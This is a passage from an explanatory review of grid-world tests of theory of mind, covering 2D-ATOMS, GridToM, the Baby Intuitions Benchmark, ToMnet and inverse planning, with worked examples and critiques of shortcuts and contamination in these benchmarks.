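They first argue that simulations can cover more of theory of mind, since people infer mental states from movement, gaze and surroundings as well as from words. A story usually states events that the tested model would have to work out from a board, and it often conveys a difference in what two characters can see with just the word "not". But the gain is smaller than the word "situated" suggests. The models in this study read text, as in a story-based test, with coordinates in place of rooms and names. They never saw the board as an image or moved anything on it. A grid figure also has no face or tone of voice, which limits what the emotion task can test.

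The second argument is that a simulator can avoid contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, by generating boards that did not exist when the model was trained. Training data may include psychology papers that describe the classic tasks. *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models* (2024) reports that GPT models had memorised ToMi, a widely used set of belief stories, word for word. On that set, prompting methods that left the original wording unchanged worked best, as one would expect if the models recognised the text.

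That protection lasts only while the boards are new. The public release, sled-umich's *2D-ATOMS* (2023), has been on the file-sharing site Hugging Face since October 2023, and models trained since then may have seen these exact items. Its file list includes a file of finished items for each of the ten tasks and a loading script, but no program for generating more items. Ma and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks keep a private set of items for evaluation.

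A model can also apply a familiar plot to a new board. Li and colleagues suggest that so many models failed the true-belief items because they had learned the pattern of false-belief tests and overlooked the open door. GPT-3.5 made much the same mistake with Mark's cat in Ullman's altered story.

The third argument is that a simulator can remove many of the accidental clues found in story tests. Many story tests fill in a few templates, so sentence structure or word order can reveal the answer. A simulator can vary the layout, starting positions and actions across any number of items.

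Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, warn that grid-world tests have shortcuts of their own. In one experiment they discuss, modelled on studies of chimpanzees, a subordinate agent learned to take food when a dominant agent could not see the food and to stay away when the dominant agent could. A rule that combines the dominant agent's position and direction with the food's position would produce the same behaviour, so the subordinate could appear to take the other agent's point of view without any idea of what that agent sees. Similar rules based on positions and distances may also be enough to pass simulated false-belief tests. Aru and colleagues offer these rules as possible explanations and do not show that the agents used them. They also note that people sometimes rely on such shortcuts, for instance when another task occupies their attention.

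The agents in those experiments had practised one task many times for a reward, so they had many chances to find a rule that worked on that board. A language model that answers 2D-ATOMS items without such training has no such chance, and random layouts make board-specific rules less useful. The model could still use regularities that hold on every board.

In the sample item, the agent has walked forward and then turned once. Another turn would either undo the first or send the agent back the way it came, and a shortest route never includes either. The next action must therefore be "forward", wherever the box is. A model that has learned this rule gets the item right without inferring what the agent wants.

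The percept task may contain another shortcut. Short-sighted agents make more wrong turns, so their action lists are probably longer, and a model could do well just by judging the length of the list. Designers could test for this by including short-sighted agents that happen to make few wrong turns and far-sighted agents that have a long way to go. Ma and colleagues write that simulation reduces the risk of shortcuts without removing it, and that grid-world tests still need careful design.

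Grids are a good way to test theory of mind if the test uses the control they offer. A designer can change one door or one starting position, leave everything else alone, and see whether the model's answer changes as it should. A fixed set of 1,000 separately scored items uses little of this control. GridToM tests only beliefs, but it uses more of the control. It combines 27 maps, two starting arrangements, two orientations and six movement sequences, each in a true-belief and a false-belief version, to make 1,296 items.

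### Results on newer models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a rerun of the full 2D-ATOMS set on a leading current model. The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 date from 2023 and are a poor guide to what models can do now. Newer work uses different boards or questions.

In GridToM, Li and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025. On the text version, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro solved every first-order pair, and DeepSeek-V3 solved 84.4%. Second-order pairs were much harder, and the best model solved about half of them.

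Tsvilodub and colleagues tested 48 open models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 22 theory-of-mind datasets. They sorted the datasets by ATOMS category, partly using labels from Ma and colleagues. Larger models did better. Knowing a dataset's categories also helped predict how well a model would do on it, and whether the dataset involved percepts seemed to matter most. This supports reporting a separate score for each category, since a single average would hide differences between them.

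The most recent models tested on a grid are in *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). A figure on the grid wants to bring two coloured blocks together, and the tested model sees part of the figure's route and must say which two. Two small models trained to find goals that would explain the figure's actions had the highest accuracy, ahead of much larger models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The training more than doubled their accuracy. The items were visual, so a wrong answer could also come from misreading the picture.

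In a second experiment, the model had to keep guessing the goal while the figure moved, so that a helper could assist. With GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash, the helper saved no time because it kept changing direction as the model's guesses changed. Zhang and colleagues ran both models without extended reasoning in this experiment because the helper had to act in real time, so the result may understate what the models can infer with more reasoning.

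## Testing desire and intention: reading goals from movement

A figure that walks towards a red ball probably wants it, but the strength of that evidence depends on the rest of the board. The walk reveals a good deal about the figure's goal if it passes two blue balls on the way, but almost nothing if walls block every other direction. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009) proposed a way to calculate how strong such evidence is. Researchers still use their method as a model of how people infer goals and as a standard of comparison for neural networks.

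### Inverse planning

Planning starts from a goal and finds actions that achieve it. Inverse planning starts from the actions. The observer lists the goals an agent might have, works out how an agent with each goal would probably act, and gives more weight to goals that make the observed actions likely:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(goal) × ∏ P(action | state, goal)

P(goal) is the probability the observer gave to the goal before seeing any movement. The sign ∏ means multiplying the probabilities of all the actions on the path, and ∝ means the observer then scales the results to add up to 1.

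The observer also needs a probability for each action. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, use what they call the standard assumption, which makes an action likelier the more it shortens the way to the goal:

P(action | state, goal) = exp(−β × cost of this action) ÷ Σ exp(−β × cost of each available action)

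The cost of an action is the total effort of reaching the goal if the agent starts with that action. The parameter β controls how consistently the agent chooses low-cost actions. At β = 0 the agent moves at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always taking the shortest path. An observer has to allow for mistakes, because otherwise one wasted step would permanently rule out the agent's real goal.

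### A worked example

In the sample item from 2D-ATOMS, the agent starts at (2, 2) facing left, with a key directly below it and a box at (4, 4). Suppose the two goals are equally likely at the start and β = 1. Let the cost be the number of turns and steps the agent still needs after the action to face the object. This leaves out the action itself, which always counts as one move and so doesn't affect the comparison.

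The agent first turns left and now faces the key. If it wants the key, it needs no more moves, whereas a right turn would have left two moves and a step forward would have left three. The weights are exp(0) = 1, exp(−2) = 0.14 and exp(−3) = 0.05, so the probability of a left turn is 1 ÷ 1.19 = 0.84. If the agent wants the box, a turn either way leaves five moves and a step forward leaves six, so the probability of a left turn is 0.42. The probability that the agent wants the key is now 0.84 ÷ (0.84 + 0.42) = 0.67.

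| Action | Its probability if the agent wants the key | Its probability if the agent wants the box | Probability afterwards that the agent wants the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left, to face down | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Turn left, to face right | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Move forward | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.03 |

The fourth action, another step forward, brings the probability below 0.01. If the agent never made mistakes, the second turn would already have ruled out the key. With β = 1, the key's probability after that turn is 0.39, because such an agent often turns the wrong way. With β = 2, it would be 0.20.

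The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If the agent had chosen boxes nine times out of ten on earlier boards, the observer might give the key a starting probability of 0.1, and the first turn would raise it only to 0.18.

A simulator's answer key records the agent's goal. Inverse planning measures how much a path reveals about that goal, so a designer can use it to find items that no observer could answer with confidence, such as a question about the goal that shows only the agent's first action.

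### Wanting something that is not there

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) used short animations on a grid to show that people can attribute goals that an agent doesn't reach. An observer who assumed that agents walk straight to what they want could attribute only the goals they reach.

In the animations, a student leaves an office to buy lunch from a food truck. There are three trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. In one animation, the student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, finds the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Although the Mexican truck never appears, viewers judged that the student liked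 Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building.

Baker and colleagues' model produces the same inference by inverse planning, with two additions. Its agent sees only what is in its line of sight, and it plans from its beliefs about the trucks rather than from their actual locations. The observer therefore weighs combinations of a desire and a belief. If the agent wants Mexican food and expects the Mexican truck to be round the corner, that explains both why it walks past the Korean truck and why it returns.

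Sixteen people rated 73 animations for how much the agent liked each truck and what it had expected to find in the far spot. In a second experiment, 176 people saw only the path of someone looking for a favourite food cart and had to work out where three invisible carts stood. Baker and colleagues compared the average judgements with their full model, two reduced versions of it, and a formula based only on movement cues, such as whether the agent moved towards a truck. The figures below are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

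| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Positions of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The agent knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The movement cues predicted belief ratings about as well as the full model did, so those ratings alone are weak evidence that people reason as the model does. The better evidence is that the model used one set of principles to predict all three kinds of judgement well, which the cue formula failed to do even though Baker and colleagues fitted ten weights to the first experiment and 48 new ones to the second.

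The 0.91 for desires also calls for caution. The 73 animations fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back, and people's desire ratings hardly varied within a type. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual animations had no detectable relation to the desire ratings. The model seems to capture how desire ratings differ between types, but not the smaller differences within them.

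Answers here are judged by how well they agree with people's answers. The researchers designed the student's paths themselves, so the student has no true preference. In 2D-ATOMS, the agent's rewards determine the right answer, whether or not people would give it.

Both versions of the question depend on cost. When the student goes straight to the nearby Korean truck, neither people nor the full model can clearly rank all three trucks. Walking round the building takes effort, and the effort is what makes the ranking visible. More generally, if an agent knows about two objects and chooses the farther one, then

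value of the far object − value of the near object > cost per step × extra steps

An agent that takes the nearer object may prefer it, or may simply not want to walk.

### ToMnet

Inverse planning requires someone to specify how agents see and plan, and what penalty each movement carries. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid this by training a neural network, ToMnet, to predict the behaviour of many different grid-world agents. One part of the network summarises what an agent did in past episodes, and another summarises what it has done so far in the current one. From these summaries, ToMnet predicts the agent's next action, the object it will eventually take and the squares it will visit.

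In the goal experiments, each agent moved on an 11-by-11 board with random walls and four objects. Every agent had its own reward for each object, always below 1, and lost 0.01 for each move. After seeing one past episode, ToMnet predicted what the agent would do on a new board, and its predictions broadly matched the agent's behavior.

Rabinowitz and colleagues then raised the penalty for each move to 0.5 for a fifth of the agents. The penalty for two extra steps now exceeded the reward for any object, so these agents generally took whatever was closest. ToMnet learned to distinguish the two kinds of agent from a single path, without being programmed with the rule that a detour reveals a preference. After an agent took a long detour to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the orange object from anywhere on the next board. It predicted that an agent that had taken the shortest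 path to a green object would generally take something nearby.

For a false-belief test, Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents that could see only a five-by-five square around themselves. These agents had to visit a star before taking their preferred object. When an agent stepped on the star, the four objects had a one-in-ten chance of changing places. The agent adjusted its course if it saw the change, but otherwise headed back to where its object used to be.

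This makes a grid-world version of the Sally-Anne task. The agent sees a blue object it likes and walks away to the star, and then the objects change places. A longer walk puts the blue object's old position out of view. ToMnet correctly predicted that agents would respond to nearby swaps and carry on as before after distant ones, even though it received the whole board, including swaps the agents could not see. It did so even when its training included no swaps.

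Changes more than two squares away had no immediate effect on the agents, but ToMnet predicted that some of them would. A network would make this error if it had learned only that nearby things matter more, but not if it had learned exactly what the agents could see. Aru and colleagues warn about this kind of shortcut in grid worlds. Rabinowitz and colleagues call ToMnet's design very straightforward and give it no special credit. They conclude that this kind of theory of mind can arise simply from observing competent agents that see only part of their world.

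Learning from examples also requires a lot of data. According to the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger, ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant. He calculated that an infant who learned the same way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day (cited in Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*).

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

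In *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021), Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues turned experiments with infants into grid-world animations that both infants and machines can watch. They objected that earlier evaluations, including ToMnet's, drew training and test episodes from the same distribution, which makes it hard to tell how flexible a model's understanding is.

Each episode begins with eight trials that show how an agent behaves. The final trial has two versions, one expected and one unexpected. Infants tend to look longer at unexpected events. Gandhi and colleagues measured a neural network's surprise by its largest prediction error during the trial. The network gets an episode right if this error is larger for the unexpected version, so guessing scores 50%.

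The preference task follows a 1998 experiment by the psychologist Amanda Woodward. Infants of five and nine months repeatedly saw a hand reach left for a ball rather than right for a bear. After the toys changed places, the infants looked longer if the hand reached left again, for the bear. They seem to have expected the person to prefer the ball, not the left side. In the grid-world version, an agent goes to the same object in roughly the same place eight times, and then the two objects change places. In the unexpected ending, the agent follows its old route to the other object. This ending looks more like the earlier trials than the expected one does, so an observer that judges by appearance will mistake it for the expected one.

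Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks inspired by ToMnet. Two predicted the agent's actions and one predicted the next video frame. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues later tried inverse planning on the same tasks.

| Task | What the observer should expect | Three neural networks | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | The agent goes to its usual object in the new place | 26–48% | 99.7% |
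| Several agents | A new agent may not share the first one's preference | 48–50% | 99.2% |
| Blocked goal | The agent may settle for the other object if it cannot reach its favourite | 74–82% | 99.7% |
| Means to an end | The agent fetches a key only if a barrier blocks its goal | 67–80% | 98.5% |
| Efficiency | An agent that has moved efficiently will go on doing so | 83–89% | 96.0% |

On the preference task, two of the networks performed at chance. In about 70% of trials they predicted that the agent would go to the closer object, whatever it had chosen before. The third scored 26%, far below chance, because it had learned that the agent preferred a place. All three had trained on thousands of episodes in which agents chose consistently between two objects, but those objects were right next to the agent. The networks did not combine what they had learned about preferences with what they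 had learned about navigating the board.

The networks scored well on efficiency overall, but they had a similar weakness. They scored between 50% and 74% on episodes where the agent had moved inefficiently from the start, which should have led an observer to stop expecting efficiency from it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' inverse planner succeeded by learning from the eight trials. It starts with uncertain estimates of what the agent prefers and how efficient it is, and updates both after each trial. By the final trial, it assigns a high probability to the usual object, much as the key in the worked example started with a probability of 0.1 because the agent was known to like boxes. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had built in the rules of movement, the use of keys, and the assumption that goals are objects rather than places. That last assumption is most of what the preference task tests. The near-perfect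 scores show that inverse planning is sufficient for these tasks, but not how a system could acquire those assumptions on its own.

*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) tested 11-month-old infants on the benchmark and found that they expected agents to direct their actions at objects. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions* (Hein and Diepold) found that a video transformer, a newer kind of neural network, matched infants more closely than the earlier networks had, but still made errors.

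### What the 2D-ATOMS tasks measure

None of these systems is a language model. The three 2D-ATOMS tasks on intention and desire test language models on similar questions in text, and the infant and food-truck tasks help to show what the 2D-ATOMS tasks leave out.

The sample item comes from the next-action task. In the main text of their paper, Ma and colleagues describe the goal as given, but it is withheld in their appendix and the printed prompt. This matters because a model that knew the goal would only have to plan a route.

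Even with the goal withheld, the model may not need to infer it. In the sample item, the agent has reached (4, 2) and faces down, and a model can answer correctly by just continuing the path. A model that wrongly concluded the agent wanted the key would also answer correctly, because the shortest way to the key begins with a step forward, followed by a right turn and one more step.

This is hard to avoid when the only evidence is part of one shortest path. Ma and colleagues never end the path at the point where the routes to the two objects separate, and after that point the agent often only has to keep going. A designer could ask what the agent's goal is, or could show what the agent chose on earlier boards, as the Baby Intuitions Benchmark does, and then ask what it will do where the routes separate.

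In the current-subgoal task, a locked door separates two rooms. The agent must pick up a key, go through the door and reach an object on the other side, in as few steps as possible. The tested model is given part of the path and must identify which of these three things the agent is trying to do. GPT-4 scored 91% without an example and 96% with one. Corrected for guessing, these scores are about 87% and 94%.

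Those are high scores, but the steps always come in the same order. The key is always in the starting room and the object is always in the other, so a model needs to check only whether the agent has picked up the key and passed the door. It can do this by tracking state, without understanding why the agent fetches the key. The infant benchmark has a better version of this task, in which the barrier sometimes does not block the goal, so the agent has no reason to fetch the key. The three neural networks scored about 99% when predicting that an agent would go straight to its object if there was no barrier. They scored between 47% and 63% when they had to recognise that the key was worth fetching only if the barrier blocked the way.

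Neither intention task tests commitment, because nothing on the board changes while the agent is moving.

In the preference task, the board contains six objects, three each of two types, such as blue and white balls. The agent must pick up any three as quickly as it can, and taking many steps reduces its reward. Half of the agents have a preference, and they earn ten times as much for the type they prefer as for the other.

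The large difference in reward makes preferences visible, but it also makes a simple rule very effective. A model could name the colour when all three collected balls match and answer "no preference" otherwise. Suppose the agents follow their incentives, so that an agent that prefers blue collects the three blue balls and an agent with no preference collects whichever three are quickest to reach. Only two of the 20 ways to choose three balls from six give three of the same colour. If each set is equally likely to be the quickest, an agent with no preference will collect three matching balls on one board in ten. The rule would be wrong only on those boards, and since the agent has no preference in half of the cases, it would score about 95%.

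An ideal observer would also check whether the agent had gone out of its way, and would score about 97.5%. With 100 items, that score couldn't be reliably distinguished from the colour rule's. A high score on this task would therefore show that a model can work out which balls the agent picked up, but it would be very little evidence that the model understands that agents reveal a preference by what they give up. Even so, Ma and colleagues list preferences among the things that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 predicted poorly. Since the colour rule should work so well, the models may have failed at the earlier step of working out from coordinates and directions which ball the agent had picked up.

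Pairs of boards would make a better test. On one board, the three white balls are the quickest to collect, but the agent goes farther to collect the three blue ones. On the other, the blue balls are the quickest to collect, and the agent collects them. The agent collects the blue balls both times, but only the first board shows a preference. The right answer for the second board is that the path does not show whether the agent has a preference, an option that 2D-ATOMS does not offer.

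### A model with beliefs and desires that can be edited

We can also test whether a system uses desires and beliefs to predict behaviour by changing them and seeing whether its prediction changes. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built a neural network for this purpose in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*. Its input is the movements of simulated pedestrians, who walk to one of 24 destinations in six categories, such as places to eat and places to attend class. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that some destinations are closed.

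The network receives ten of a pedestrian's past walks, five recent ones and the current walk so far. It uses the past and recent walks to estimate how much the pedestrian likes each destination and whether the pedestrian thinks it is open. It then uses only these estimates and the current walk to predict where the pedestrian is going. A researcher can overwrite an estimate, for example by setting the pedestrian's belief about a café to "closed", and rerun the prediction.

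Guessing would give the right destination about 4% of the time. Halfway through a walk, the network was right in 36% of cases, and an inverse planner whose assumptions about movement closely matched the simulator's was right in 35%. By the end of the walk, when the pedestrian had arrived, the planner was right in 93% of cases and the network in only 56%. Doering and colleagues attribute the network's lower final accuracy to the way it averages over the whole path, which dilutes the last step.

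Editing desires worked well. At the halfway point, replacing a pedestrian's estimated preferences with an equal liking for every destination in another category raised that category's predicted probability by an average of 34 percentage points. A milder replacement, based on the network's average estimates for that category, raised it by about 15 points.

Editing beliefs had much less effect. Marking the pedestrian's actual destination as closed lowered its predicted probability by 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 points for new ones. When Doering and colleagues grouped the results by pedestrian, the effect for familiar pedestrians was borderline significant. Removing the belief estimates changed accuracy by less than one point. One likely reason is that no pedestrian thought more than five of the 24 destinations were closed, so the network had few false beliefs to learn from.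 In question sets about people in a household, by contrast, models have done worse on goals than on beliefs.

A change in the right direction is also easier to achieve than a correct prediction. Doering and colleagues made the same edits to the simulated pedestrians themselves and recorded which destinations the pedestrians then chose. The network predicted the exact destination in 6% to 22% of cases, depending on the kind of edit and the set of pedestrians. The right destination was among its top five predictions in 33% to 47% of cases.

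Doering and colleagues point out that a language model has no separate belief or desire estimates to overwrite. A tester can roughly imitate overwriting one by adding a sentence to the prompt, such as "the agent thinks the café is closed", and checking whether the predicted destination changes. This shows whether the model can use a stated belief, but not whether it can infer one from movement.

The network learned from the simulator's labels, which gave every pedestrian's true preferences and beliefs. Recordings of real people lack these labels, so Doering and colleagues suggest substitutes. For example, the places people often visit could be evidence of what they want, and changing route only after a service disruption is announced could be evidence of what they believe. They say these signals are noisy for any one person but may be usable across many.

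## Testing perception, knowledge and belief: who saw what

In a grid-world test, what an agent could see determines what it knows. If the agent misses a change, it is left with a false belief.

*CogToM* (2026), a benchmark for language models based on tests of human cognition, treats the link between percepts and knowledge as a separate ability. It defines this ability as understanding that someone who had no chance to look or listen may lack the knowledge. The word "may" allows for people who learn by being told, a possibility that most grid-world belief tasks leave out.

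### A procedure for tracking beliefs

Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, turned this chain into a program that helps language models with story-based tests. The program keeps one record of the true state of the world and a separate record of what each agent believes. It goes through the events in order and does four things for each one:

1. Update the true record.
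2. Work out which agents witnessed the event.
3. Make the same change in the record of every witness.
4. Leave all other records as they were, even if they are now wrong.

False beliefs come from the fourth step. When an agent enters a room, the program also copies the room's contents into the agent's record and deletes anything that conflicts with them, so a false belief lasts only until the agent sees the truth. In the stories, agents witness everything that happens in the room they are in, while on a board a designer would use lines of sight and doors to determine what they witness.

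To answer "Where will Sally look for her marble?", the program looks up the marble in Sally's record rather than in the true one. Second-order questions need nested records, such as a record of what Anne thinks Sally believes. The program changes a nested record only if every agent named in it witnessed the event. If Anne moves the marble while Sally is out, Anne's own record changes, but her record of Sally's belief stays the same.

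The program needs nᵐ records for n agents and questions that nest m beliefs, so it needs 4 for two agents at the second order and 64 for four agents at the third. Sclar and colleagues stopped at the second order, the highest that existing datasets tested.

With this help, GPT-3's accuracy on ToMi, a widely used set of belief stories, rose by 38 percentage points to 92%. The program made the language model's task easier by removing the sentences that the character had not witnessed and rephrasing the question as "Where is the marble?", so the model could answer by reading what was left.

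*Towards Symbolic Factual Change in DEL* (2019) formalizes the Sally-Anne story in dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how events change what agents know. It needs only two true-or-false statements, "Sally is in the room" and "the marble is in the basket."

### The Red and Green ball task

The belief tasks in 2D-ATOMS use a main room with three side rooms, a ball, and two agents named Red and Green. The agents can see everything in the room they are in and can see into other rooms through open doors. The table applies the four steps to the scenario Ma and colleagues describe.

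| Event | Who sees it | Where the ball is | Where Red thinks it is | Where Green thinks it is | Where Green thinks Red thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green puts the ball in Room 2 | Both | Room 2 | Room 2 | Room 2 | Room 2 |
| Red goes into Room 1 and shuts the door | Both | Room 2 | Room 2 | Room 2 | Room 2 |
| Green moves the ball to Room 3 | Green | Room 3 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 2 |
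| Green goes into Room 2 and shuts the door | Green | Room 3 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 2 |
| Red goes to Room 3 and finds the ball | Red | Room 3 | Room 3 | Room 3 | Room 2 |

The first-order question concerns Red's belief after the third event. The answer is Room 2.

The second-order question, asked after the last event, is where Green thinks Red believes the ball is. By then both agents correctly believe it is in Room 3. But Green was behind a shut door when Red found the ball, so Green still thinks Red believes it is in Room 2, which is again the correct answer. A model that worked out only what each agent believes about the ball would answer Room 3. Ma and colleagues also made versions in which the agents see different things or the events happen in a different order.

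The procedure gives the right answer to both questions, but it has two weaknesses. One is that it cannot infer an unseen event from that event's result. Green did not see Red find the ball, so the procedure's record of what Red thinks Green believes still places the ball in Room 2. A person in Red's place would realise that Green must have moved the ball, since nobody else was there, and so must know where it is.

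The procedure's other weakness is that it assumes witnesses know about one another. Suppose Red had secretly opened the door a crack and watched Green move the ball. Both agents would be witnesses, so the procedure would give the wrong answer that Green thinks Red knows about the move. A later grid-world test uses this kind of situation.

### Inferring sight and knowledge from behaviour

In the belief task, the tested model reasons forwards from events to a belief, and Red does not have to do anything that reveals that belief. The percept and knowledge tasks in 2D-ATOMS require reasoning backwards from what an agent does to what it could see or already knew. This makes them more like the tasks that inverse planning solves, where an agent's goal is inferred from its actions.

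In the percept task, a short-sighted or far-sighted agent has to reach a ball in another room as fast as possible. Its wrong turns, such as walking into a dead end, are evidence of how far it can see. A wrong turn suggests short sight only if a far-sighted agent would have avoided it. The designers scattered obstacles around the rooms to block the agent's view, so even a far-sighted agent may not see that a passage leads nowhere. To judge a wrong turn, the model has to infer what was visible from the cell where the agent turned.

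The task is also quite different from the percept tests for children, in which a child judges what a person can see from a particular place. In 2D-ATOMS, the model has to infer a lasting feature of the agent's eyesight from a whole trajectory.

In the knowledge task, an agent has to collect two objects in a fixed order. The objects are in two of four rooms, and the designers tell the agent where one of them is. If the agent knows where an object is, it goes straight to that room. Otherwise it searches the rooms it has not explored. The tested model must infer from the route whether the agent knew beforehand where one of the objects was.

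The agent gets this knowledge from its instructions, so the task tests the link between knowledge and action. It does not test whether the model understands that seeing leads to knowing.

Luck also limits how well anyone can do. Suppose three rooms are left to search, an agent without the information picks one at random, and half of the items concern an object whose location the agent knew. One uninformed agent in three will then go straight to the right room. When the model sees a direct route, the probability that the agent knew is

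1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 75%

A search shows that the agent did not know. The best strategy is to answer "yes" for direct routes and "no" for searches, which would be right about 83% of the time. The belief task has no such limit, because the events fully determine the answer.

In 2023, Ma and colleagues found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were weak at recognising limited perception, missing knowledge and higher-order beliefs. They did not list first-order belief as a weakness. One possible reason is that the models' training data contained many stories like Sally-Anne, and far fewer accounts in which what someone can see must be inferred from a list of turns.

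### Knowing who saw what, and using it

A model may answer a belief question wrongly because it lost track of who saw the change, or because it knew this but failed to work out the belief. In *Perceptions to Beliefs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested these two steps separately on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They used stories from ToMi and conversations from FANToM, a dataset of group conversations in which some people leave and come back.

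For the perception step, the models had to list who perceived each sentence of a story or each remark in a conversation. They averaged 78% accuracy on ToMi and 93% on FANToM, and their accuracy was about the same whether or not the scenario contained a false belief.

For the belief step, Jung and colleagues gave the models a correct list of who had perceived what and then asked the usual questions. Even with this list, the models did worse on false beliefs than on true ones, and in most conditions their scores hardly improved. Jung and colleagues attribute this partly to weak inhibitory control, meaning that the models failed to suppress information that the character did not have.

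Jung and colleagues also tried a remedy in which the model first listed who had perceived what, a simple program deleted everything the character had missed, and the model answered from the remaining text. Scores rose, especially on false-belief questions. As with Sclar and colleagues' records, the program did the step the models did poorly, so the higher scores are for the model and program together.

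In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues gave the false-belief task to 41 models with public weights. Only 34% were sensitive to what the story implied about the character's knowledge. Larger models were more sensitive, but none fully accounted for the effect in people.

Stories can also leave it unclear who saw what. Sclar and colleagues give an example from ToMi. Oliver and Ethan are in the front yard, and an object is in a basket. Ethan goes to the kitchen, and Oliver moves the object to another container. According to the answer key, Ethan still thinks the object is in the basket. People's answers agreed with the key 80% of the time when the object was a hat moved to a box, but only 20% of the time when it was an apple moved to a pantry. A pantry is usually in or near a kitchen, so people assumed that Ethan would see Oliver put the apple there.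 On a board, coordinates would specify the pantry's location.

### GridToM

Li and colleagues use this control in GridToM, their set of paired true-belief and false-belief items. Each item combines a short video with a text, and each map has three coloured rooms and two agents. One of the agents moves itself instead of moving a ball.

In one story, the white agent goes into the red room and shuts the door while the yellow agent watches. The yellow agent then goes into the green room, leaving the door open in the true-belief version and closing it in the false-belief version. The white agent then moves to the purple room. The question is which room the yellow agent thinks the white agent is in. The answer is "purple" if the green door is open and "red" if it is closed.

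In the true-belief version, the text states that the yellow agent can see everything happening outside the green room, and in the false-belief version, that it can see nothing there. The tested model therefore only has to infer the agent's belief from what the agent can see, which is the step that Jung and colleagues found difficult for models.

GPT-4o scored 14.2% on the true-belief items when given only the text, and 6.2% when also given seven frames of the video. People who had the video and text scored 99.9% on both true and false beliefs.

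In GridToM, GPT-4o answered as if an agent lacked information that the text had given it. Jung and colleagues found the opposite mistake, with models tending to credit characters with information they lacked. Both mistakes could occur because a model makes little use of what the text says a character perceived and relies on something else, perhaps the actual state of the world in one test and the familiar false-belief plot in the other. A benchmark containing only one kind of item would miss one of these mistakes.

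People also had some trouble when they saw only the video. Their true-belief score dropped to 84.6%, while their false-belief score stayed at 99.8%. In GridToM, an agent behind an open door can see everything outside, including places a person couldn't see through a real doorway. Li and colleagues think this misled some participants. A designer who wants people and models to agree about what an agent sees should either use realistic lines of sight or explain the rule.

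The second-order items depend on precise timing. As the white agent leaves the red room, it sees that the green door is closed. At that moment, the yellow agent opens the door and sees the white agent leave. The yellow agent now knows about the move, but the white agent thinks the yellow agent does not. Sclar and colleagues' procedure would get this wrong. Because both agents witnessed the move, it would record each as knowing that the other saw it.

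With text alone, Doubao-1.5-Pro solved 50.9% of these pairs, DeepSeek-V3 41.4% and GPT-4o 39.9%. People solved 96.3%, and random guessing would solve 25%.

In the sample items that Li and colleagues print for the second-order true-belief version, the answers seem to be swapped. In one, the white agent sees that the green door is open, so it should think that the yellow agent knows about the move to the purple room, but the printed answer is "red". People given both video and text agreed with the answer key on 99.9% of these items, so the mistake is probably only in the printed samples.

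### Beliefs inside the models

Li and colleagues also looked for beliefs inside two small models, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL, each with about seven billion parameters. Models of this kind process text in a series of layers, and each layer contains many attention heads, components that gather information from different parts of the input. For each head, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the head's output x and estimates the probability that a statement about an agent's belief is correct:

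probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ·x + b))

Training sets the weights θ and the constant b. Probes were accurate on many heads in the middle and later layers but not on those in the earliest layers. The models therefore contained the information needed to tell a correct belief statement from an incorrect one, even though they often answered the questions wrongly.

To test whether the models used this information, Li and colleagues changed the outputs of the most informative heads while the models were answering, pushing them in the direction that the probes associated with a correct belief. With video and text, Qwen2-VL's score on first-order pairs rose from 23.6% to 31.2%, and LLaVA-Next-Video's rose from 0.8% to 22.0%. The change clearly affected the answers, but Qwen2-VL ended up slightly above the 25% expected from random guessing, and LLaVA-Next-Video slightly below it.

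The probes' training data also leaves room for doubt. For false-belief stories, it paired correct belief statements with a video from the agent's limited view and incorrect ones with a video of the whole board. A head that only distinguished the two kinds of video could therefore have helped a probe succeed. A stricter test would use the same video for both and change only the belief statement.

### ToM-SSI

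In the tests so far, an agent learns about the world by seeing it. *ToM-SSI* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and Bulling, 2025) added communication and larger groups. Up to four agents stand on a grid, and each starts with some of four pieces of information. An agent can hear another only from an adjacent cell. All agents know what the others knew at the start and can see them move, but must infer what the others learn later.

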